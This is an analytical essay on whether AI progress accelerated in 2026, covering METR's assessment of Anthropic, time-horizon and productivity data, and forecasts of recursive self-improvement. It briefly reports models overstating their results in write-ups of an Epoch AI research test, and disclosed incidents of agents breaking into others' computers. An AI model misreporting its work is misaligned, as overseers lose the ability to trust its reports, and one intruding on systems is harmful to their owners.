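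Kaplan concludes that pretraining loss is a guide to the least a model can do. A model with a low loss is probably capable, but one with a higher loss may be more capable if its developers trained it well after pretraining. Kaplan therefore argues against limiting loss alone, since companies could respond by doing more reinforcement learning.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve without any change in loss. He used open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, so he could measure their loss. At a fixed loss, their ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured loss on code, web text or mixed data. Ivanov isn't sure the result holds for the leading companies' models, but if it does, a loss curve misses about half of their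 improvement in benchmark scores.

The mismatch reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster but ECI kept rising at about the same rate. The METR Capability Index (MCI), a combined index that Kinniment and colleagues used in their November update, showed no matching acceleration either. METR had expected one, because loss probably tracks at least some aspects of intelligence.

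In a December 5 note, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output, the text a model writes while working on a problem. Both indices let models write a lot before answering, so a model that uses the extra text well can score higher without a better base model. OpenAI's models have varied in how much of their improvement came from better base models and how much from better use of extra output.

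Suppose, with invented figures, that the index gained 1 point from better pretraining and 13 from better use of output in 2025, then 7 from each in 2026. The total gain would be 14 points in both years, while the loss curve would bend sharply. For this to happen, gains from better use of output must slow down just as gains from pretraining speed up. A company would cause both changes by moving researchers and computing power from reinforcement learning back to pretraining.

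The note's explanation would also partly support a forecast that otherwise looks wrong. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the rapid gains from reinforcement learning would begin to fade in 2026, and they may have done so while pretraining made up the difference. METR says its explanation is only a possible one and that its notes get less review than its research reports. A good test would be to compare old and new models, allowing each the same amount of output.

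### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders usually see only the models that a company releases. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how fast the company was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the project.

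METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On that estimate, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

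The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of ECI. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

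The choice of starting date can change the ratio even more. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* looks at Anthropic's calculations from earlier in 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more than Claude Opus 4.6 had two months before. With a break at Opus 4.5, Anthropic's rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With a break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28, but this larger ratio depends almost entirely on one unusually good model.

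In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's graph in several ways. METR had rejected the idea that Anthropic's scores jumped once with Mythos and then continued at the old rate. But dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fit the data quite well. That figure is within METR's range, and more of the gain would then come from a single jump that may not recur.

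Readers can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on the missing evidence. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

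Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had considerably sped up its research, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the company might plausibly have passed a factor of two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

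The two estimates roughly agree on the size of the speed-up, which is reassuring, but they rest on much of the same internal data. Benchmark scores support the doubling fairly well. The claim that AI caused 80% of it is much less certain. It is a judgment by people who saw evidence the public can't see, and they called it substantially uncertain.

### One speed-up for each company

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, responded to METR's report with a different explanation. The break of 2024 in the best ECI scores was really a speed-up at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models, overtook its competitors and for a while set nearly all the records. Anthropic's scores show no such change in 2024. They began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up.

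Each company therefore had one speed-up of about twofold, at a different date. The field is not moving about four times as fast as before 2024, as it would be if it had sped up twice. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up shouldn't simply be due to large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to help from coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

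The different dates also make it less likely that uneven points on the index explain the speed-ups. OpenAI's speed-up came when the best models scored in the 130s, and Anthropic's came when its models scored around 150. If points became easier to gain above a certain score, both companies should have sped up at about the same score.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet complicates nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic released it in February 2025 with reasoning training, and it scored 10 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released eight months earlier, at nearly the same loss. That is 15 points a year, about Anthropic's normal rate before the break, so Anthropic was already gaining from reinforcement learning without any speed-up. nostalgebraist could reply that the break may have come only when Anthropic began using reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, but outsiders don't know when that happened.

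METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to. The main difference is in their predictions for 2026. If Anthropic's speed-up repeated OpenAI's earlier one, its scores should stay on the new, steeper line. If better AI is making research faster, the line should keep getting steeper as Anthropic's models improve. The sharp improvement in its November model would fit the second account, but single models have scored above the trend before.

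The industry's best scores should eventually help show whether Anthropic's faster rate is right. Anthropic's version of the index scores o1 and o3 within about two points of Epoch AI's, so the two scales are similar. If Anthropic leads the field and gains 29 points a year, the public index can't keep rising by only 14. Through November 2026, Epoch AI still found that the public index was rising in a straight line. Unreleased models, which the public index leaves out, may explain some of the difference, but a gap growing by 15 points a year would be hard to miss for long.

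### When AI-assisted research speeds itself up

AI-assisted research can produce anything from a single gain to runaway growth. A simple model counts how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles in a year. Call this number d. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling makes it good enough to produce r doublings the next year:

d(next year) = r × d(this year)

The table starts with one doubling in the first year.

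| | Doublings in years 1 to 4 | Total gain after 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 3.7-fold |
| r = 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 16-fold |
| r = 1.2 | 1, 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 | 41-fold |

If r is 0.5, each improvement helps less with the next one, and efficiency never rises more than fourfold, or two doublings. If r is 1, efficiency doubles every year, which is exponential growth. If r is above 1, each year brings more doublings than the last, so growth is faster than exponential.

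Research has other inputs too. Human researchers and new chips would produce some number of doublings, h, without any help from AI:

d(next year) = h + r × d(this year)

When r is below 1, the number of doublings per year now rises towards h/(1 − r). If h is 1 and r is 0.5, it goes from 1 to 1.5, then 1.75, and levels off near 2. Growth is still exponential, but about twice as fast as at the start. A company could therefore double its pace because of AI and then see no further acceleration.

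METR's central estimates fit this case, but they also fit a much larger eventual speedup. If Anthropic's old pace is 1, its present pace is 2, of which AI contributes 0.8 and everything else 1.2. If the pace has already settled at 2, r is 0.4, because 1.2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2. But if the AI now helping is mainly the product of earlier work at the old pace, r is 0.8, because 1.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The pace then rises to 2.8 and eventually approaches 6. A single estimate of the pace can't distinguish between these cases, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 allows many others.

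The value of r rises if AI takes over more kinds of research work, and falls if good ideas become harder to find. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is relevant evidence, but bottlenecks often become visible only after everything around them has sped up.

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI which makes engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of researchers' work. They also need computing power to run experiments, and access to it is one likely bottleneck. Better algorithms account for only part of progress, perhaps 60 to 80%, and more computing power and data account for the rest.

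The effect shrinks when AI speeds up only part of a project. If engineering takes half of a project's time and becomes 1.6 times as fast, the whole project becomes 1.23 times as fast. Even if engineering took no time, the project would only be twice as fast. To go further, AI would also have to speed up the other half, which includes choosing experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them.

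Engineering may have sped up a great deal. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies individual researchers were more than twice as productive. Code output rose much more than productivity because people write more code when it takes less effort, including code they would not have thought worth writing before.

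### Forecasts and a test of automated research

Forecasters differ mainly in how they expect this feedback to develop. Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whose model allows for strong feedback, gave mid-2028 as his median date for an Automated Coder. Kwa's simpler model, which METR published in February 2026, has only eight adjustable settings and predicted 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. After reading METR's report on Anthropic, Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, less than a year away.

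Epoch AI tested part of the process directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026. It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. Two of the models had never seen the human method. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

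These results are compatible with the forecast for an Automated Coder, because writing software and inventing a training method are different jobs. A company could automate all its programming while people still supplied the main ideas. In the equation, r might then stay below 1, giving faster exponential growth without a runaway. If overstated write-ups like these mean people have to check every claim, AI can also produce results faster than researchers can safely use them.

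The test is stronger evidence against the idea that models could already carry out the whole research process in mid-2026. It covers only one method, though, and many human researchers would also fail to invent a particular advance on request. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it. To measure progress fairly, Epoch AI would need to repeat the test with a discovery too recent for the newer models to know about.

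## What records of real work and economic use show

Epoch AI's test gave models one research problem under controlled conditions. Companies also use their models for real research every day, and in 2026 OpenAI and Google began publishing the results.

### How OpenAI counts successes

OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) explains the method. Researchers delegate jobs to coding agents during their ordinary work. An AI classifier then looks for evidence of how each job turned out, and OpenAI groups the jobs by the estimated time a person would have needed. METR, by contrast, chooses its tasks in advance and pays people to do many of them while timing them.

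OpenAI excludes jobs whose outcome is uncertain, which can make the reported success rate too high or too low. If 40 jobs in 100 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%.

Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person still had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), used an updated method to estimate how often agents finished without human intervention. The table gives its results, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

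| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains in seven months, but researchers may have changed what they delegate. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work and raised the share of monitoring from 20% to 60%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% with no change in the models. Changes in delegation could also hide some of an agent's improvement, if people who have come to trust it give it harder jobs of the same length.

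OpenAI also announced in its September post that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day, because the intern works under human direction and the 35% includes only work that agents finished alone.

Google's account is more cautious. In October, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating parts of the work. In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's progress and faster launches, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was describing AI that helps scientists design,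 train and debug its successors, which is close to the partial automation described in the October report. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster, so his remark is weak evidence that the October finding is out of date.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who foresaw the fall in solar power prices, thinks the company records discredit the best-known charts of AI progress. He had already questioned whether self-improving AI would take off in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, published in September (Naam, 2026).

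In his November argument, Naam uses METR's results to convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a time horizon at 80% success. He then compares that horizon with the length of task at which the same company's models succeed 80% of the time in its own work. The converted horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114. Naam also argues that the gap is widening. He projects a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios put the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

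Twelve minutes is consistent with agents finishing nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, because success rates in the OpenAI table change slowly with task length. The following estimates come from treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints) and drawing a logistic curve of the kind METR uses through them.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
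| Task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The fit is crude because each curve has only two points, and the 80% lengths lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the October figure is close to Naam's 12 minutes. The table also suggests that his claim of slow progress depends on the success rate he chose. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% has hardly changed, but at 50% its doubling time has been between METR's original seven months and its recent 3.6 months.

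One of the three objections Naam responds to is that some of the jobs people delegate are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug in code it has no permission to change, or to get a good result from an idea that doesn't work. If 15% of jobs are impossible at every length, an agent that succeeds at 80% of all jobs must succeed at 94% of the possible ones, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. With a curve of METR's average steepness, that makes the 80% horizon about a fifth as long and the 50% horizon two-thirds as long. If 20% of jobs are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

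Impossible jobs could also explain why the 80% horizon seems stuck. As an agent nears the highest success rate it can reach, its scores on short and long jobs become more similar. The fitted curve then gets shallower, and its 80% point stays where it is even though the agent has improved at every job that can be done. The 80% figures shouldn't count as evidence of slow progress until somebody measures how many of the jobs are impossible.

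Another objection is that the index may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons, but noise in the index can't account for Naam's main result. The index has recently risen 14 points a year while the horizon has doubled every 3.6 months, so each doubling corresponds to about 4 points. For the estimated horizon to be wrong by a factor of 33, the index would have to be off by about 21 points, far more than the uncertainty in a typical score.

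The projection for September is much less secure. It puts the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours. METR's 50% horizons are usually about five times as long as its 80% horizons, so the projection implies more than 130 hours at 50%. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, which corresponds to only about 8 hours at 80%, or 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Most of the apparent widening from 33 to 133 therefore comes from a projection that exceeded METR's own measurements. The two ratios also compare different things, since the lower one matches each company's models with their own index scores and the higher one uses the best model from anywhere.

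That difference also mostly answers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead. An Anthropic lead could increase the ratio of 133, but it would not affect the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's models only with each other. Anthropic has not published success rates like OpenAI's. The Rundown AI describes Anthropic's own measure, the share of research and development work that Claude led, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under supervision, so a task can count even if an engineer had to step in. Naam is right that outsiders need comparable data from Anthropic.

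The human times may not be comparable either. METR's times are for people new to a project. On METR's own software, such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, adjusting for this difference would shrink the 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold, and impossible jobs could account for much of what remains.

Naam's practical point is much harder to answer. People who delegate 15-minute jobs to an agent and find that one in five fails have to check every job, whatever caused the failures. His ratios are good evidence against reading METR's chart as a list of jobs a company can hand over unsupervised, but poor evidence that the trend in the chart is wrong.

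### Freelance projects and open problems

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures finished work more directly. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The average project took a professional about 29 hours. Human judges compare an AI agent's result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

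In October 2025 the best agent produced passing work on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. This is strong evidence of fast progress on work that somebody paid for, much of it outside programming, but it doesn't show the shape of that progress, because any two points fit any curve with two adjustable constants. The table extends three such curves that pass through both scores.

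| Curve | Mid-May 2026 | November 2026 | Late May 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 22% | 41% | 61% |
| Exponential | 10% | 41% | 168% |
| Logistic (ceiling 100%) | 12% | 41% | 79% |

The exponential curve passes 100% in about March 2027, so it must fail by then. A score from spring 2026 could help rule out the straight line, but it could hardly distinguish the exponential from the logistic curve. Anthropic's table also lists scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which were already in use in October. Most of the last 20 points therefore came from one new model. When scores jump by that much, many more measurements are needed before a fitted curve is informative.

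Progress in mathematics has been even more abrupt. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post by djbinder from December 2026, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a full year was four.

Resolving 32 problems in half a year is 16 times the record pace, and no plausible way of ranking the problems would make that ordinary. But steady improvement could produce it. Suppose the difficulties of 100 problems follow a bell curve centered on 10, with a standard deviation of 1. AI's ability rises by one unit a year, and it solves every problem below its level. As ability climbs from 7 to 12, the numbers of newly solved problems each year are 2, 14, 34, 34 and 14. The yearly count rises sharply and then falls, even though ability grows at a constant rate.

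The dates of the results also partly reflect when they were published. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results on a single day in October 2026. Its models must have produced them over a longer period, but a monthly count would put them all in October.

The number of problems solved can't grow exponentially for long when the list has only 100. If AI solved 64 more in the next six months, double the 32 solved so far, only four would remain. Mathematicians can always pose new problems, but those won't have been mentioned as often as the old ones, and fewer people will have tried and failed to solve them. The count is best read as evidence that AI passed an important threshold in 2026.

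### Trials of productivity

An AI can complete a task without saving time for the person who delegated it. To measure time saved, researchers need to compare similar work done with and without AI. Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned whether the programmer could use AI tools.

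Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and even afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. They knew their projects well enough to work quickly without AI, and they lost time writing prompts, waiting and correcting the results. The trial tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon was about an hour, so it is now mainly useful as a warning that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

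METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR warned that these figures were unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI.

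Withholding tasks from a trial biases the result. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks, and AI would halve the time for five and make no difference to the others. If the programmer withholds the five that AI would speed up, the trial will show no time saved. The more useful AI becomes, the more tasks people withhold, and the harder it gets to recruit anyone who will work without it. Trials therefore become less able to measure AI's effect on productivity as people have more reason to want to know it.

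Surveys avoid this problem, but people can misjudge how much AI helps them, as METR found in 2025. OpenAI asked 101 people at the company what they would hypothetically give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team could do as much with agents as the full team could without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That figure is plausible, but the respondents could be sincere and still wrong, as METR's programmers were when they estimated that AI saved them 20% of their time.

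Measures of activity can also mislead. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since January 2025, but they also had far more computing power. Posts to one of the company's main channels for technical help fell, apparently because people were asking agents instead. The drop is a small but fairly good piece of evidence, since nobody was trying to reduce the number of posts.

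None of these studies gives a growth rate. Going from 19% slower to 18% faster in about a year would be a big change, but the two trials had different participants and wide confidence intervals, and the second had a known bias. Showing an exponential trend in productivity would take a series of comparable trials, but METR has already found that the same design stops working as the tools improve.

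### Users, revenue and national output

Adoption is much easier to measure than productivity. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating work to agents. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, doubling about every two and a half months. Growth was fastest outside software development, the field where Codex started.

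The share of individual users who asked for at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold over the same period. That share includes users whether or not their task succeeded, and it cannot exceed 100%. The number of users is also limited by the world's population. A product with 5 million users that grew fivefold every six months would exceed that limit in less than two and a half years.

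Spending per researcher at OpenAI has also risen very fast. The table shows the value of one day's use of agents at the company's list prices. The August figures come from OpenAI's September post. The October figures come from EconoTimes, which also gives their increase since September, and the middle column is calculated from the two.

| | Mid-August 2026 | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
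| Median researcher | over $600 | about $1,480 | $2,400 |
| Researcher at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 | about $11,200 | $23,000 |

The median researcher's spending grew by a factor of about 2.5 and then 1.6, while spending at the 90th percentile grew by 1.6 and then 2.1. Two months are too few to show a steady rate. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to researchers switching to more expensive models. Agent running time supports this, because it less than doubled while the median researcher's spending quadrupled. The research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in mid-August, and the average researcher used 5.7 a day in October.

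Revenue gives a longer series. In February 2026 Anthropic put its annualised revenue at $14 billion and said that it had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years. Growth by a similar factor three years in a row is about the best evidence of exponential growth in the economic data. Revenue is also harder to inflate than a count of users, although it can rise because customers are experimenting. Growth at that rate has to end soon, because three more tenfold years would bring Anthropic's revenue to $14 trillion, nearly half the size of the American economy.

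National productivity moves on a completely different scale. American output per hour has grown by about 2% a year on average since 1947. That is exponential growth too, with a doubling time of 35 years. The economist Daron Acemoglu set out a simple way to estimate what AI might add in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024):

gain in productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving

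He estimated that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years and cut their cost by 14.4% on average. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade. Both estimates were based on the AI of 2023, and the share of tasks now looks much too low. But even at 20% of tasks, the same saving would add only 2.9% in a decade, or about 0.3 percentage points a year. In 2025 alone, the annualised quarterly growth rate of American productivity ranged from below zero to above 4%, so an effect of 0.3 points could easily go unnoticed for years.

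Acemoglu's formula leaves out new products and faster science, which could matter more than making existing tasks cheaper. But it does show how AI revenue can grow exponentially while national productivity grows slowly, because a tiny sector can multiply in size several times before it noticeably affects the total. The productivity figures therefore don't support the claim that AI is progressing rapidly, but they are only weak evidence against it.

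### Whether organisations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a different reason for the delay. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones, which fits METR's finding that models still do badly on tests of judgment.

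Electricity is the standard precedent for a new technology that takes decades to raise productivity. In 1899 electric motors drove less than 5% of the machinery in American factories. Their share reached half about two decades later, and the big gains in productivity came in the 1920s. Early adopters had replaced a steam engine with one large motor. Factories gained much more once owners rebuilt them around many small motors, each driving its own machine, which required new buildings and new ways of working.

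Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had applied similar reasoning to AI research in September, in response to Anthropic's chart of the work that Claude leads. He argued that handing a task to AI is several steps short of automating the whole process, and that automating the process still doesn't guarantee faster progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They ship products moderately faster and still need people, but it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify, leaving them the essential work in between that is hard to define. If researchers all use similar models, their ideas may also become more alike, so that each researcher produces more while the field slows down.

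One reply is that organisations are adopting AI much faster than they adopted electricity. A factory owner had to put up a new building, whereas a company can give its staff an agent in an afternoon. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex use was nearly universal within OpenAI. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the amount of text that the median researcher there generated each month with Codex and ChatGPT grew more than 50-fold. For the median employee in a legal job it grew 13-fold, though that does not mean they did 13 times as much legal work. OpenAI is also an unusually favourable case, since it makes the product and pays only what the computing costs. Adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven.

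A stronger reply is that hospitals and courts may take decades to reorganise, but a few thousand researchers at AI companies could be enough to make AI itself improve faster. METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace suggests that this has begun. OpenAI's staff interviews provide weaker evidence of the same trend. According to The Rundown AI, staff complained of agents' poor research judgment and "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

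Kapoor and his co-authors accept that AI may automate AI research, but they doubt that this must lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Their view is therefore well supported for the wider economy but much less certain for AI laboratories. It also implies that economic statistics will lag behind capability, so slow growth in those statistics does not show that capability is growing slowly.

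### Whether the summer of 2026 was hype

In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender argue that companies exaggerated a series of events and that the press repeated their claims. They say that the hacking incidents AI companies disclosed were security failures, and that the mathematical results looked less novel once experts had examined them. They also object to the phrase "rogue model" because it makes the product sound powerful and shifts blame away from the company that built it.

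Their point about blame holds up well. If a company's agents break into somebody else's computers, the company chose how to test and confine them, however capable they were. But poor security and a capable agent can both help explain a break-in, because the agent still had to find the weakness.

Gebru and Bender's argument about mathematics is much weaker now than when they made it in September. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which somebody found with Anthropic's Fable model, was already public by July. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao called it extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to turn up by brute force. Most of the later results, including OpenAI's October release, came after Gebru and Bender wrote. That release does support their view of how much outside checking matters, because OpenAI withdrew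 three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised fourteen others. But a handful of corrections among hundreds of results doesn't justify dismissing the resolution of 32 famous problems as marketing.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, replies more generally that predictions of imminent superintelligence can't easily be dismissed as the work of charlatans, because many well-informed people take them seriously, including pioneers of the field and forecasters with good records. That makes the predictions worth examining, but it is only weak evidence that they are right. Herbert Simon was also a pioneer, and his forecasts were too optimistic. Gebru and Bender's suspicion of company announcements is likewise a reason to check results rather than evidence that they are false. AI companies gain from looking powerful, so it matters that anyone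 can check a counterexample, but we can't tell from their motives whether a particular result is real.
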